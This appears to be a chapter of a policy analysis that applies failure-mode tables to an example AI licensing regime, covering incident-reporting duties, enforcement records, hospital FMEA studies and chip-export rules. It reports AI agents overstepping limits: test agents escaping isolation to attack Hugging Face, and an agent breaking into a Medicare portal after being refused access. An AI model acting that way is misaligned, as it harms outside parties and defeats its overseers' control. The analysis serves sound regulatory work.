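A developer needs a licence before it can lawfully sell its model, so it has a reason to contact the agency. A reporting duty creates no such reason, and if a developer stays silent, the agency may never learn there was anything to report. The example regime has two such duties, notifying the agency of training runs and reporting incidents.

### What a reporting duty needs

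A working duty has six parts. The example regime's incident duty has only some of them:

| Part | In the example regime | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: the event that a developer must report | "Incidents", which the law does not define | Each developer decides what counts |
| Deadline | 15 days, with no stated starting point | A developer can keep investigating and never be late |
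| Recipient | The agency | The report goes to whatever address the developer finds |
| Reader able to act | None, because the agency cannot suspend a licence | The harm continues after the report |
| Way to notice silence | None | A year of concealed incidents looks like a safe year |
| Penalty | None | Silence costs less than a report that brings bad publicity |

The parts of a reporting duty depend on one another. A large fine deters nobody if the agency cannot discover that a report is missing, and a deadline means little until the law defines the event from which it is counted.

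### What twenty jurisdictions require

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for reporting duties in the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan and the UK. They left out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites in June and July 2026, using the same search terms everywhere. They counted a law or guideline only if it defined general-purpose AI or dealt with risks specific to it, which left 101 documents. They coded each provision separately, with help from an AI model for much of the text. When a completed search found no rule, they recorded a "confirmed absence" to distinguish countries without a duty from those nobody had checked. For incident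 reporting, they recorded 78 confirmed absences and 27 operative provisions.

The researchers checked whether each of the 27 reporting provisions named a recipient, a trigger, a period and a consequence. Only six set a definite period, and 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Three provisions have both a definite period and a consequence. Two of these are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with their own AI systems. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and outside the EU no binding reporting duty applies to companies that provide models.

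A reporting duty with no stated period is hard to enforce against late reports, because the authority has to argue each case and the developer can reply that it was still establishing the facts. The EU's duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk, for example, requires reports "without undue delay". Schwab and colleagues include it among their examples and conclude that nobody can breach a duty that has no stated period. That goes slightly too far, since a developer that never reports has clearly broken the EU rule, and a court could decide that six months was undue. The EU's voluntary code of practice does set a schedule, but only for companies that sign it.

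The counts describe what the texts require, which may differ from what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a non-binding duty may work better in Japan than its wording suggests.

The study also found that several countries route AI incidents through older systems for reporting data breaches or financial crime. An AI failure that leaks no personal data and interrupts no service may therefore not have to be reported, however serious it is. None of the 20 jurisdictions imposes a binding duty to report near misses.

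Penalties can also discourage reporting, because a company that expects punishment for an incident has a reason to hide it. India's guidelines propose an incident database that carries no threat of penalty. An agency could fine developers for failing to report without giving them a reason to hide incidents, provided that the fine doesn't depend on what went wrong.

### Why a missing report is hard to notice

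A report reaches the agency only if the developer notices the incident, decides that it meets the trigger, and sends the report. If developers notice half of their incidents and report half of those, the agency learns of a quarter of them. It cannot calculate that share from its own files, which contain only the reports it received.

Laws rarely assign anyone other than the regulated company to check for breaches. Schwab and colleagues recorded 127 prohibitions on AI uses, capabilities or outcomes. Of these, 56% do not specify who would detect a breach, and most of the prohibitions that do name a monitor rely on the regulated company to monitor itself.

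Three remedies are available, and they reveal different things:

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-checks with cloud providers | A customer used enough chips for a run above 10^25 FLOP but sent no notification | Runs in the developer's own data centres or abroad, and nearly all incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | An incident that staff know about and managers conceal | An incident that nobody in the company has noticed |
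| Audits of the developer's records | Both concealed and unnoticed incidents | Most single incidents, if the auditor reads only a sample |

Cross-checks with cloud providers can help enforce the notification duty but do little for incident reports, because a provider can see how many chips a customer used but usually not what the customer's model did.

Audits have the widest reach, but the amount of material to check is enormous. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has said it spends more than $500,000 a day on having its models search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehavior by agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction. An agency is unlikely to repeat a search of that size, so its auditors would have to take samples.

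Suppose auditors examine a random 5% of a developer's test runs and recognise every incident they see. If the developer has hidden 80 incidents, each in a different run, the auditors have about a 98% chance of finding at least one. If it has hidden three, the chance is 14%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a developer that routinely hides incidents, but it would probably miss a single concealed disaster, so the agency would depend more on whistleblowers to detect one.

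Incidents that outsiders discover can also help the agency estimate how many reports are missing. If victims and independent researchers find 12 incidents in a year and developers had already reported six of them, developers probably report about half of all incidents. The true share may well be lower, since developers have less hope of hiding an incident that outsiders can see.

### The American order of 2023

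The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP and the results of their safety tests. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

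The department appears never to have published the reports or a count of them. There were probably few, since Kumar and Manning counted only two models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025, three months after the revocation. However, the order also covered runs that developers were still planning.

Keeping the reports confidential protected trade secrets, but supporters of the reporting duty then could not point to a danger that the reports had revealed. The executive order was especially easy to undo because a president can revoke one without a vote in Congress.

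### European enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The Commission's AI Office took the first formal step later that month by sending out requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security and monitoring models after release. According to Mondaq, the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their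 training data. The Swiss outlet cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that a request does not establish that a company broke the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission appears to have imposed no fine by early December.

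Four months is too short to call this weak enforcement. The Commission's information requests also partly address the problem of unreported incidents, though only when officials suspect enough to ask the right questions. A provider that has kept quiet about an incident must then either disclose it or give an incomplete answer, for which the Commission can fine it.

### California, New York and Illinois

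California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Goodwin, 2025). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the emergency office will publish anonymised figures starting in 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). The law also bars retaliation against whistleblowers and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel (National Law Review).

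The text of SB 53 therefore has most of the six parts, but its trigger soon proved too narrow. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it.

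A second weakness is in the report form. The contents Goodwin lists include the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it. The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so an official cannot tell from the report whether it arrived on time.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted against OpenAI under laws older than SB 53. He served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so he would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

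Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these claims, and many of the incidents may have fallen outside any reporting duty. OpenAI says it has investigated openly and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Still, the state learned the larger number by asking OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office says OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered, so the full extent of the incidents remains unknown.

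No one appears to have been penalized under SB 53 itself. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges OpenAI may have broken the law by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised. That allegation concerns publication rather than incident reports, and an outside group could make it because anyone can see that a public document is missing.

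*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Illinois' SB 315 is newer and also has no enforcement record to compare with California's. Federal legislation could displace such state duties before they have been in force for long.

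### The Medicare portal

One case from Australia allows a fairly exact test of a 15-day duty. On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Canberra, OpenAI gave an internal agent the task of researching public spending on medicine. When a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, refused it some information, the agent found a way in and opened non-public files. Documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes, give the following sequence:

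| Date in Canberra | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |

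The effect of a 15-day reporting duty depends on when the 15 days start. If they had started at the breach, the deadline would have been 4 July, more than a month before OpenAI is known to have noticed anything. If they had started at discovery, as in California, the report would have been due by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before the email. If they had started only when OpenAI confirmed the facts, the email might have been on time. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

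Discovery is the best of these starting points, as long as the law accepts an incomplete first report. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded to the Australian inquiry that it was better to inform those affected "even with partial information".

Even so, the duty would have removed only 14 of the 83 days. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, and a reporting deadline cannot shorten that part. A further duty to check agents' records at least every 30 days would have cut the longest permissible delay to 45 days, if the checks worked. Nobody else was likely to report the breach sooner. Information Age reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

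The recipient mattered as well. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for tips from the public, where the email sat unread for about a day and a half, and senior officials learned of it a week later. A named office with staff on duty could have saved most of that time. A report to California would not have helped the Australian government much, because SB 53 lets officials share reports only with American bodies, according to Counsel Stack's published text of the law.

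The trigger probably would not have applied either, because the incident seems to fall short of serious harm, the test that Schwab and colleagues used. The agent saw aggregate statistics and file names but no patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The report was still useful because it revealed that an outsider could make the server carry out instructions without a password. A trigger limited to serious harm would have excluded it, which is a good argument for a second, lighter duty to report unauthorised access even when it does little damage.

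Australia is now considering mandatory reports of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome them.

### Rows R1 to R4

In the example regime, R1 covers both reporting duties, while R2 and R3 concern incident reports. R4 assumes a later government wants fewer rules.

| Row | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
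| R1: no report | The developer does not report a training run or an incident | It has not noticed the incident, reads the trigger narrowly, or hides what happened | The agency does not know that a dangerous model exists or has caused harm | For training runs, the later licence application; for incidents, none | Define the trigger, check runs against cloud records, audit a sample of test records, protect whistleblowers, and fine silence |
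| R2: late report | The report arrives after the harm has spread or the vulnerability has stayed open for weeks | The law does not state when the 15 days begin | Those affected cannot protect themselves in time | The 15-day limit, once somebody settles when it starts | Start the clock at discovery, accept partial reports, and require the discovery date |
| R3: nobody acts | The agency receives a serious report and the model stays in use | The agency has no power to suspend a licence | The harm continues although officials know of it | None | Give the agency that power, and require a written decision on every serious report |
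| R4: repeal | The duty ends while developers are still building dangerous models | A new government opposes it, or nobody can demonstrate its value | The agency stops hearing from all developers at once | None | Put the duty in a statute, and publish each year what the reports led the agency to do |

The scores are illustrative and use the same scales and priority table as before.

| Row | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Priority |
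|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 9 | Blank | 9 | 81 to 810 | High unless occurrence is 1 |
| R2 | 6 | Blank | 7 | 42 to 420 | Low to high |
| R3 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 270 | High |
| R4 | 9 | Blank | 1 | 9 to 90 | Low to high |

R1 is the hardest of the four failure modes to detect, and sample audits would provide the occurrence score it lacks. R2 scores 7 for detection because the agency cannot recognise a late report without knowing when the developer discovered the incident. If the form included a field for that date and auditors checked some of the answers, the score might fall to 3.

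R3 scores 10 for occurrence because the regime gives the agency no power to suspend a licence, whatever a report contains. A developer might withdraw the model voluntarily, but the agency cannot count on that. The agency would notice this gap when it received the first serious report, but outsiders might not, especially if the law kept reports confidential, as California's does.

The American order lasted about 15 months, but one repeal is not enough to estimate how often governments repeal such duties, so R4's occurrence score stays blank. Its RPN cannot exceed 90, because everybody notices a repeal and the detection score is therefore low. That low score is misleading, since noticing a repeal does not restore the reports, and a team would do better to rank R4 by its severity.

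## How many real failures such tables anticipate

Rows T1 to R4 list 13 ways the example regime could fail. No regulator appears to have compared such a list with what actually went wrong, but several hospitals have.

### Two teams, one process

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, had two teams from the same English hospital trust separately analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises what the teams produced:

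| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of all risk priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

Only about a third of each team's failure modes also appeared on the other team's list. Together the teams found about 83 different failure modes, and 17 of them (20%) were on both lists. They agreed slightly less on remedies, where 9 of their 56 different recommendations (16%) came from both teams.

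The scores differed even more. The average risk priority number was about 23 in one table and about 90 in the other, and the teams disagreed on the five most important failures. The hospital's spending on safety would therefore have depended on which team it asked.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed. If team 1 found a third of the failure modes team 2 found, it may have found about a third of all failure modes. That would put the total at about 150, with more than 60 on neither list. The true total could be higher, because colleagues from one trust tend to overlook the same things, or lower, if the teams sometimes described the same failure in different words.

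### Tables compared with recorded incidents

Shebl and colleagues (2012) checked the two teams' tables against the trust's own incident reports. Of 52 reports about the two drugs, 22 concerned the kind of treatment the teams had analysed. Thirteen of these (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

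The incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009, and the teams met in 2009. The tables therefore missed failures that had already happened in the same hospitals, including the most commonly reported type.

A check at a British cancer centre gave a similar result. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* compares a table of 36 failure modes for lung radiotherapy with 38 incidents staff reported over two years. Thirteen of the incidents were not in the table. Six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and two were scans that nobody took. One was a failure to tell a patient about a change of treatment, and the last was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable. The study's explanation is that the team had mainly discussed wrong actions and paid little attention to delays and omissions.

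*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairer test of foresight at a German university hospital, because the table was finished before the incidents were reported. It had anticipated five of six incidents that affected treatment and 17 of 31 near misses.

| Study | Incidents compared | Of a listed type | Most common miss |
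|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 22 | 13 (59%) | Omitted doses |
| British lung radiotherapy study | 38 | 25 (66%) | Delays |
| Kornek and colleagues | 37 | 22 (59%) | A second record for the same patient |

The three results are close, but they do not establish a general rate, because staff report only some incidents and a coarse row such as "the plan is wrong" matches more incidents than a precise one. An earlier radiotherapy study by Yang and colleagues might have helped, but later papers disagree about its result. The British study says Yang's table missed 13 of 33 incidents, while Kornek and colleagues say it identified 13.

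The failures missed in the British study were mostly mild, and none of the 38 incidents harmed a patient. The rows that Kornek and colleagues added later, however, had about the same risk priority numbers as the original ones. They had excluded reports of problems that could not have led to an unintended dose of radiation, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Scores and process maps

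The tables were less accurate about how often failures would happen than about which types would happen. The teams in the 2012 study expected most of the listed failures at least once a month, while the staff who reported matching incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams also tended to give severity scores of 5 to 7 to failures that had caused little or no harm. Shebl and colleagues suggest that people who imagine a failure may assume its worst effect.

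However, incident reports are a poor standard for judging how often failures happen. In one comparison that Shebl and colleagues cite, a hospital's reporting system captured only about 6% of the harmful events found by reviewing patients' records. Some of the teams' high estimates could therefore have been right.

Team members also disagree with each other. In the British radiotherapy study, members first scored 34 failure modes alone, and for half of them the scores differed by more than five points on at least one scale. After discussion, they gave "the wrong patient is called for treatment" scores of 10, 2 and 2. The resulting risk priority number of 40 ranked it 31st out of 36, although the hospital considers this a mistake that must never happen.

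The process map held up better than any other part of the exercise. For the 2012 study, a researcher followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks and drew her own map, and its main steps matched those on both teams' maps. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, conclude that mapping the process together seems valuable, but they advise against using the scores to set priorities. Hospital staff interviewed by Shebl, Franklin and colleagues mostly liked the method's structure and the mixed teams, though some found it subjective.

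The staff time required is also an argument against elaborate scoring. Westgard quotes an estimate of 96 hours for an average hospital FMEA, based on eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half. The British team needed only about 30 hours, because one member drafted the map and the list for the others to correct.

### Adding incidents to the table

Kornek and colleagues linked their table to the hospital's reporting system. When something goes wrong, a staff member opens a screen for that step of the treatment and sees a button for each failure mode in the table, plus one for a new issue. If the issue is new, a safety officer works backwards from the incident to the failures that could have contributed to it. A team reviews the rows proposed for the table, and those it accepts become new buttons.

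Staff sent in 304 reports in 15 months, which led to 16 new rows and brought the table from 23 rows to 39. The reports were much less useful for correcting scores. Kornek and colleagues changed only one occurrence score, for organs that staff had left unmarked or marked wrongly on the scans used to plan treatment. That failure had 68 reports, while the next most common had 11, which was too few to show that its score was wrong. The team never lowered a score, because a lack of reports might only mean that staff had not reported the failure.

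### What carries over to a regulator

An agency can have two teams make separate tables and then combine them. Since hospital teams overlooked omissions and delays, the agency's teams should take particular care over the questions "not done" and "too late". The agency can also add a row after every incident, including those in other countries.

The statistics are hard to apply to a regulator because it acts so rarely. The German hospital delivered more than 58,000 treatment sessions during the study and still could correct only one occurrence score. The agency in the example regime makes 20 licensing decisions a year. If it got one in 20 wrong, it would still have about a 36% chance of a year without a mistake, so it would learn very little from such a year. It could not simply borrow another agency's scores either. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* warns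 against analysing the published scores together, because the studies it covers define their scales differently.

Two other differences make an AI regulator's task harder. A company may study a law to find ways around it, which patients do not do with a hospital's procedures. And a researcher can check a hospital's process map by watching people work, but the map of a planned agency can be based only on the text of the law.

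### A test against AI rules since 2023

The 13 rows can still be compared with the record of AI rules, provided that the criteria are fixed in advance. An event qualifies if it falls between January 2023 and early December 2026 and meets one of two conditions. Either an AI rule, or a chip rule aimed at AI, did not achieve its purpose, or a model did something that the example regime is supposed to prevent or reveal. The marks are:

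- **Listed:** a row names what went wrong, and its action would have largely fixed it.
- **Partly listed:** a row names only part of what went wrong, or its action would have fixed little.
- **Missed:** no row names what went wrong.

The test is biased by hindsight, because most of the events predate the rows and some rows are based directly on them. T4, for instance, is largely based on the EU's unrevised threshold. A row doesn't show foresight by matching the event that inspired it, so the last column identifies these cases. The selection of events also favours failures that somebody noticed.

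| Event | Closest row | Mark | Reason | Did it shape a row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in September 2026 | T4 | Listed | A yearly deadline would have forced a decision | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 came near the state of the art from below that threshold | T1 | Partly listed | EU law already contains the power that T1 recommends | Yes |
| President Trump revoked the US reporting order | R4 | Listed | Repealing a statute would have taken a vote in Congress | Yes |
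| The US stopped enforcing its worldwide chip-licensing rule | R4 | Partly listed | An agency can also leave a statute unenforced | No |
| Chinese companies rented computing power that they could not buy | T4 | Partly listed | T4 covers late revision, but only of a number | No |
| Of 27 incident-reporting provisions in 20 jurisdictions, 19 state no penalty | R1 | Listed | R1 recommends fines for silence | Yes |
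| California's report form omits the date of discovery | R2 | Listed | R2 recommends requiring that date | Yes |
| Australia learned of the Medicare breach after 83 days | R2 | Partly listed | R2's action would have saved only 14 days | Yes |
| California's reporting duty did not cover the attack of July 2026 | R1 | Partly listed | R1 asks for a definition, and California had one that was too narrow | Yes |
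| Models under test reached outside companies' systems in July 2026 | None | Missed | Every licensing row assumes that the danger begins with release | No |

Of the ten events, four are listed, five are partly listed and one is missed. Allowing for hindsight, this is no better than the hospital results, because all four listed events had shaped a row. Of the three events that had not shaped a row, two are partly listed and one is missed. Three events are too few for a percentage, but they offer no evidence that the rows anticipate new failures well.

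No event in the table tests rows L1 to L5. Few governments license AI models, and L1, L3 and L4 describe mistakes that an agency would have trouble noticing. The lack of a match is therefore weak evidence against these rows.

The worldwide chip-licensing rule in the fourth row is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty during that period about which parts of the rule were still valid. R4 anticipates that a government may end a duty, but not that it may keep the duty in law without enforcing it.

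### Chips that could be rented but not bought

The United States requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides the applications. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* extended the requirement to chips shipped to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from buying through branches abroad.

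The rule did not expressly cover a Chinese company that rented time on chips in somebody else's data centre. BIS had also advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything, since it ships no goods, software or technology to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies therefore appeared free to rent chips they could not lawfully buy. An article in the National Law Review (2026) connects this with a sudden rise in chip imports by Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. It adds that some of the chips were probably smuggled on to China.

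BIS knew about remote access well before it closed the gap. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clear authority over cloud services, but Congress did not pass the bill. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China, on the condition that recipients screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. That condition applied only to chips sold under those licences, so it did not settle what Chinese companies could rent elsewhere.

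BIS released a rule on 15 November 2026 that took effect four days later. It is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these places.

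The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP". A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. By the draft treaty's estimate of how fast these chips work, a customer just under the limit could reach the example regime's threshold in about 21 weeks.

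If a data centre later starts serving restricted customers, its operator needs permission for the change, even for chips already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters also have to collect evidence of how the data centre checks its own customers. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use.

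The rule's text still does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre, because those chips have never been exported. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so a company could probably stay under it by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. It could hardly combine the rented chips for one large training run, but it could use them to run finished models.

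The dispute over retroactivity is about what the 2023 rule already prohibited. BIS now says the words "for an entity" always covered more than shipments to Chinese companies. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS includes any data centre where a restricted company remotely used more than half the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

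Suppose a foreign data centre has 10,000 H100s. If a Chinese company was the intended user of 6,000 of them at the time of export, BIS's reading is that such an export has needed a licence since 2023. If the company was to use only 4,000, the old rule did not apply on this ground, but the new one would, because 4,000 H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 63 million.

BIS's reading has some basis, because a data centre built mainly for one customer can reasonably be called a purchase for that customer. But it is hard to reconcile with the earlier advice on computing services and with BIS's support for a bill that would give it the power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centres "contestable", and WilmerHale doubts whether existing law authorises every part of even the new rule. A company that relied on the old advice has a good argument that it had no fair warning.

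The answer affects which row the failure belongs in. If the critics are right, the rule had a gap, and BIS needed new wording or a new statute to close it. T4 anticipates that kind of slow revision. If BIS is right, the rule covered many of these deals for three years and nobody enforced it, so clear guidance in 2023 could have prevented much of the problem. None of the 13 rows anticipates an agency that has a power but does not make its scope clear.

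The new rule will also test the table on an outcome that isn't yet known. Data centres that already supply restricted companies with "significant" computing power must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. Row L2 predicts late decisions whenever applications exceed an agency's capacity. If BIS decides these applications on time despite a sudden increase, that will count against L2, or at least show that an agency can find extra capacity when it has to.

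### Harm before release

The AI models that reached outside companies' systems in July 2026 were still under test, and their developers had not yet released them.

A licence like the one in the example regime would not have applied, because a developer needs it only before release. The agency might not have received an application, let alone tested the model. It could have learned from a notification that a large training run was taking place, but not what the model would do in a test. The duty to report incidents might have applied afterwards, depending on whether "incident", which is undefined, covers events during testing.

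None of the rows L1 to L5 describes this, because each begins with an application. By FMEA's definitions, the licence did not fail, because its function is to keep unreviewed models off the market and these models were not on the market. The mistake comes earlier in the analysis, in a list of functions that treats testing as a way to discover danger and does not account for the danger a test can itself pose.

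The team could have found the problem by asking "too late?" about harm instead of release, since a decision made before release can still come after the damage. The hospital teams made a similar mistake when they listed wrong doses but not missing ones, because they too looked for errors only within the steps they were reviewing.

Requiring a licence before every internal test would close the gap, but developers test many versions of a model, and an agency that can review 20 models a year could not keep up. A more practical rule would set standards for isolating models during tests and require permission only for tests of especially dangerous abilities. The agency would then need inspectors who can judge whether a test environment is secure, which is a different skill from judging a finished model.

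The chip case has a parallel in the example regime too. The regime requires a licence for release but does not define the term. A developer could keep its model on servers abroad and let customers in the country use it over the internet, much as Chinese companies used chips without importing them. Following the German hospital's practice, both failures can go into the table as new rows:

| Row | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control | Action |
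|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: remote use | People in the country use an unlicensed model that runs abroad | The law does not say whether remote access counts as release | The public uses a model that the agency has not reviewed | None, if the developer also trained the model abroad | Define release to include remote access, and publish guidance on unclear cases |
| A2: harm before release | A model causes harm outside the developer's systems during testing | The licence applies only from release, and no rule covers test environments | Outside companies suffer damage before the agency has examined the model | None before the harm; incident reports, if the trigger covers tests | Set standards for isolating models, and require permission for the most dangerous tests |

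### Failures that tables catch well

For each of the four listed events, an analyst could have found the weakness by comparing the rule's text with a list of functions, without predicting what any company would do.

Failure-mode tables are good at revealing a single function that nobody is assigned to carry out. Missing powers and penalties are the clearest example, because a team that asks who performs the function "sanction" will notice the empty cell. The tables also work well for deadlines that have lapsed or never existed.

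Such tables are worse at anticipating failures when every office performs its function as written and the harm arises in some other way. Renting chips abroad and testing models before release were ordinary activities, and neither was a step in the licensing process. A legislature would therefore benefit most from such a table while drafting a law, when filling an empty cell requires only an amendment. To find those other ways, it would have to ask developers, cloud companies and security researchers how they would get the same result without triggering the rule.

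## Interactions between failures that separate rows do not show

The tables for the example regime have 15 rows: T1 to T4 for the threshold, L1 to L5 for the licence, R1 to R4 for the reports, and A1 and A2 from the comparison with real events. Each row describes one failure as if no others occurred. Checking all 105 pairs would take too long, so looking for particular kinds of interaction is more practical. Five kinds are worth checking in a regime that combines a threshold, a licence and reports.

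### A queue that weakens the reviews

Row L2 assumed a steady 30 applications a year. Suppose instead that the agency receives 15 in its first year, within its capacity of 20, and that the number grows 60% a year, roughly the rate implied by Kumar and Manning's forecast of models above 10^25 FLOP.

| Year | Applications | Full reviews | Backlog at year's end | Wait for a new applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
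| 1 | 15 | 15 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 24 | 20 | 4 | About ten weeks |
| 3 | 38 | 20 | 22 | About 13 months |
| 4 | 61 | 20 | 64 | More than three years |

A team that made its table in the first year would find no backlog and could reasonably give late decisions an occurrence score of 1. Two years later, the right score is 10, even though the law has not changed.

Few developers would accept a wait of three years, and officials would be under pressure to clear the queue. Without more reviewers, the quickest way to do that is to spend less time on each model. An agency that wanted to decide all 61 applications in the fourth year could give each about a third of a full review. The comparison below assumes that one application in 20 is dangerous, that a full review recognises 80% of dangerous models, and that a shortened review recognises 50%. It also assumes that the agency with shortened reviews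 has used them since the second year.

| In year four | Full reviews | Shortened reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Models decided | 20 | 61 |
| Dangerous models among them | 1 | 3.1 |
| Dangerous models licensed | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Backlog at year's end | 64 | 0 |

Shortening reviews makes the agency's records look better, because they show its decisions and backlog but not which licensed models are dangerous. It replaces L2, a failure anyone can notice, with L1, which is among the hardest to detect. L2 had only a medium priority because the team scored the severity of a long wait at 5. If the team counted dangerous licences as an effect of the queue, severity would rise to 9 and the row would be a high priority under the carmakers' handbook.

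A shortage of reviewers could also contribute to capture and lead to a gap in coverage. Reviewers with little time repeat fewer tests and rely more on the developers' own summaries, which is one of the causes of capture in L3. The queue would also give developers a reason to ask for a higher threshold and embarrassed officials a reason to agree. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove many applications at once, but it would also exempt every model between the old threshold and the new one.

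None of these steps is inevitable, since the legislature could hire more reviewers or exempt models similar to ones already licensed. But readers will find little warning of them in the table. Although a team can write "shorter reviews" in L2's effect column, under the single-failure rule it must score L1 as if the agency decided every application on time.

### Remedies that create new failures

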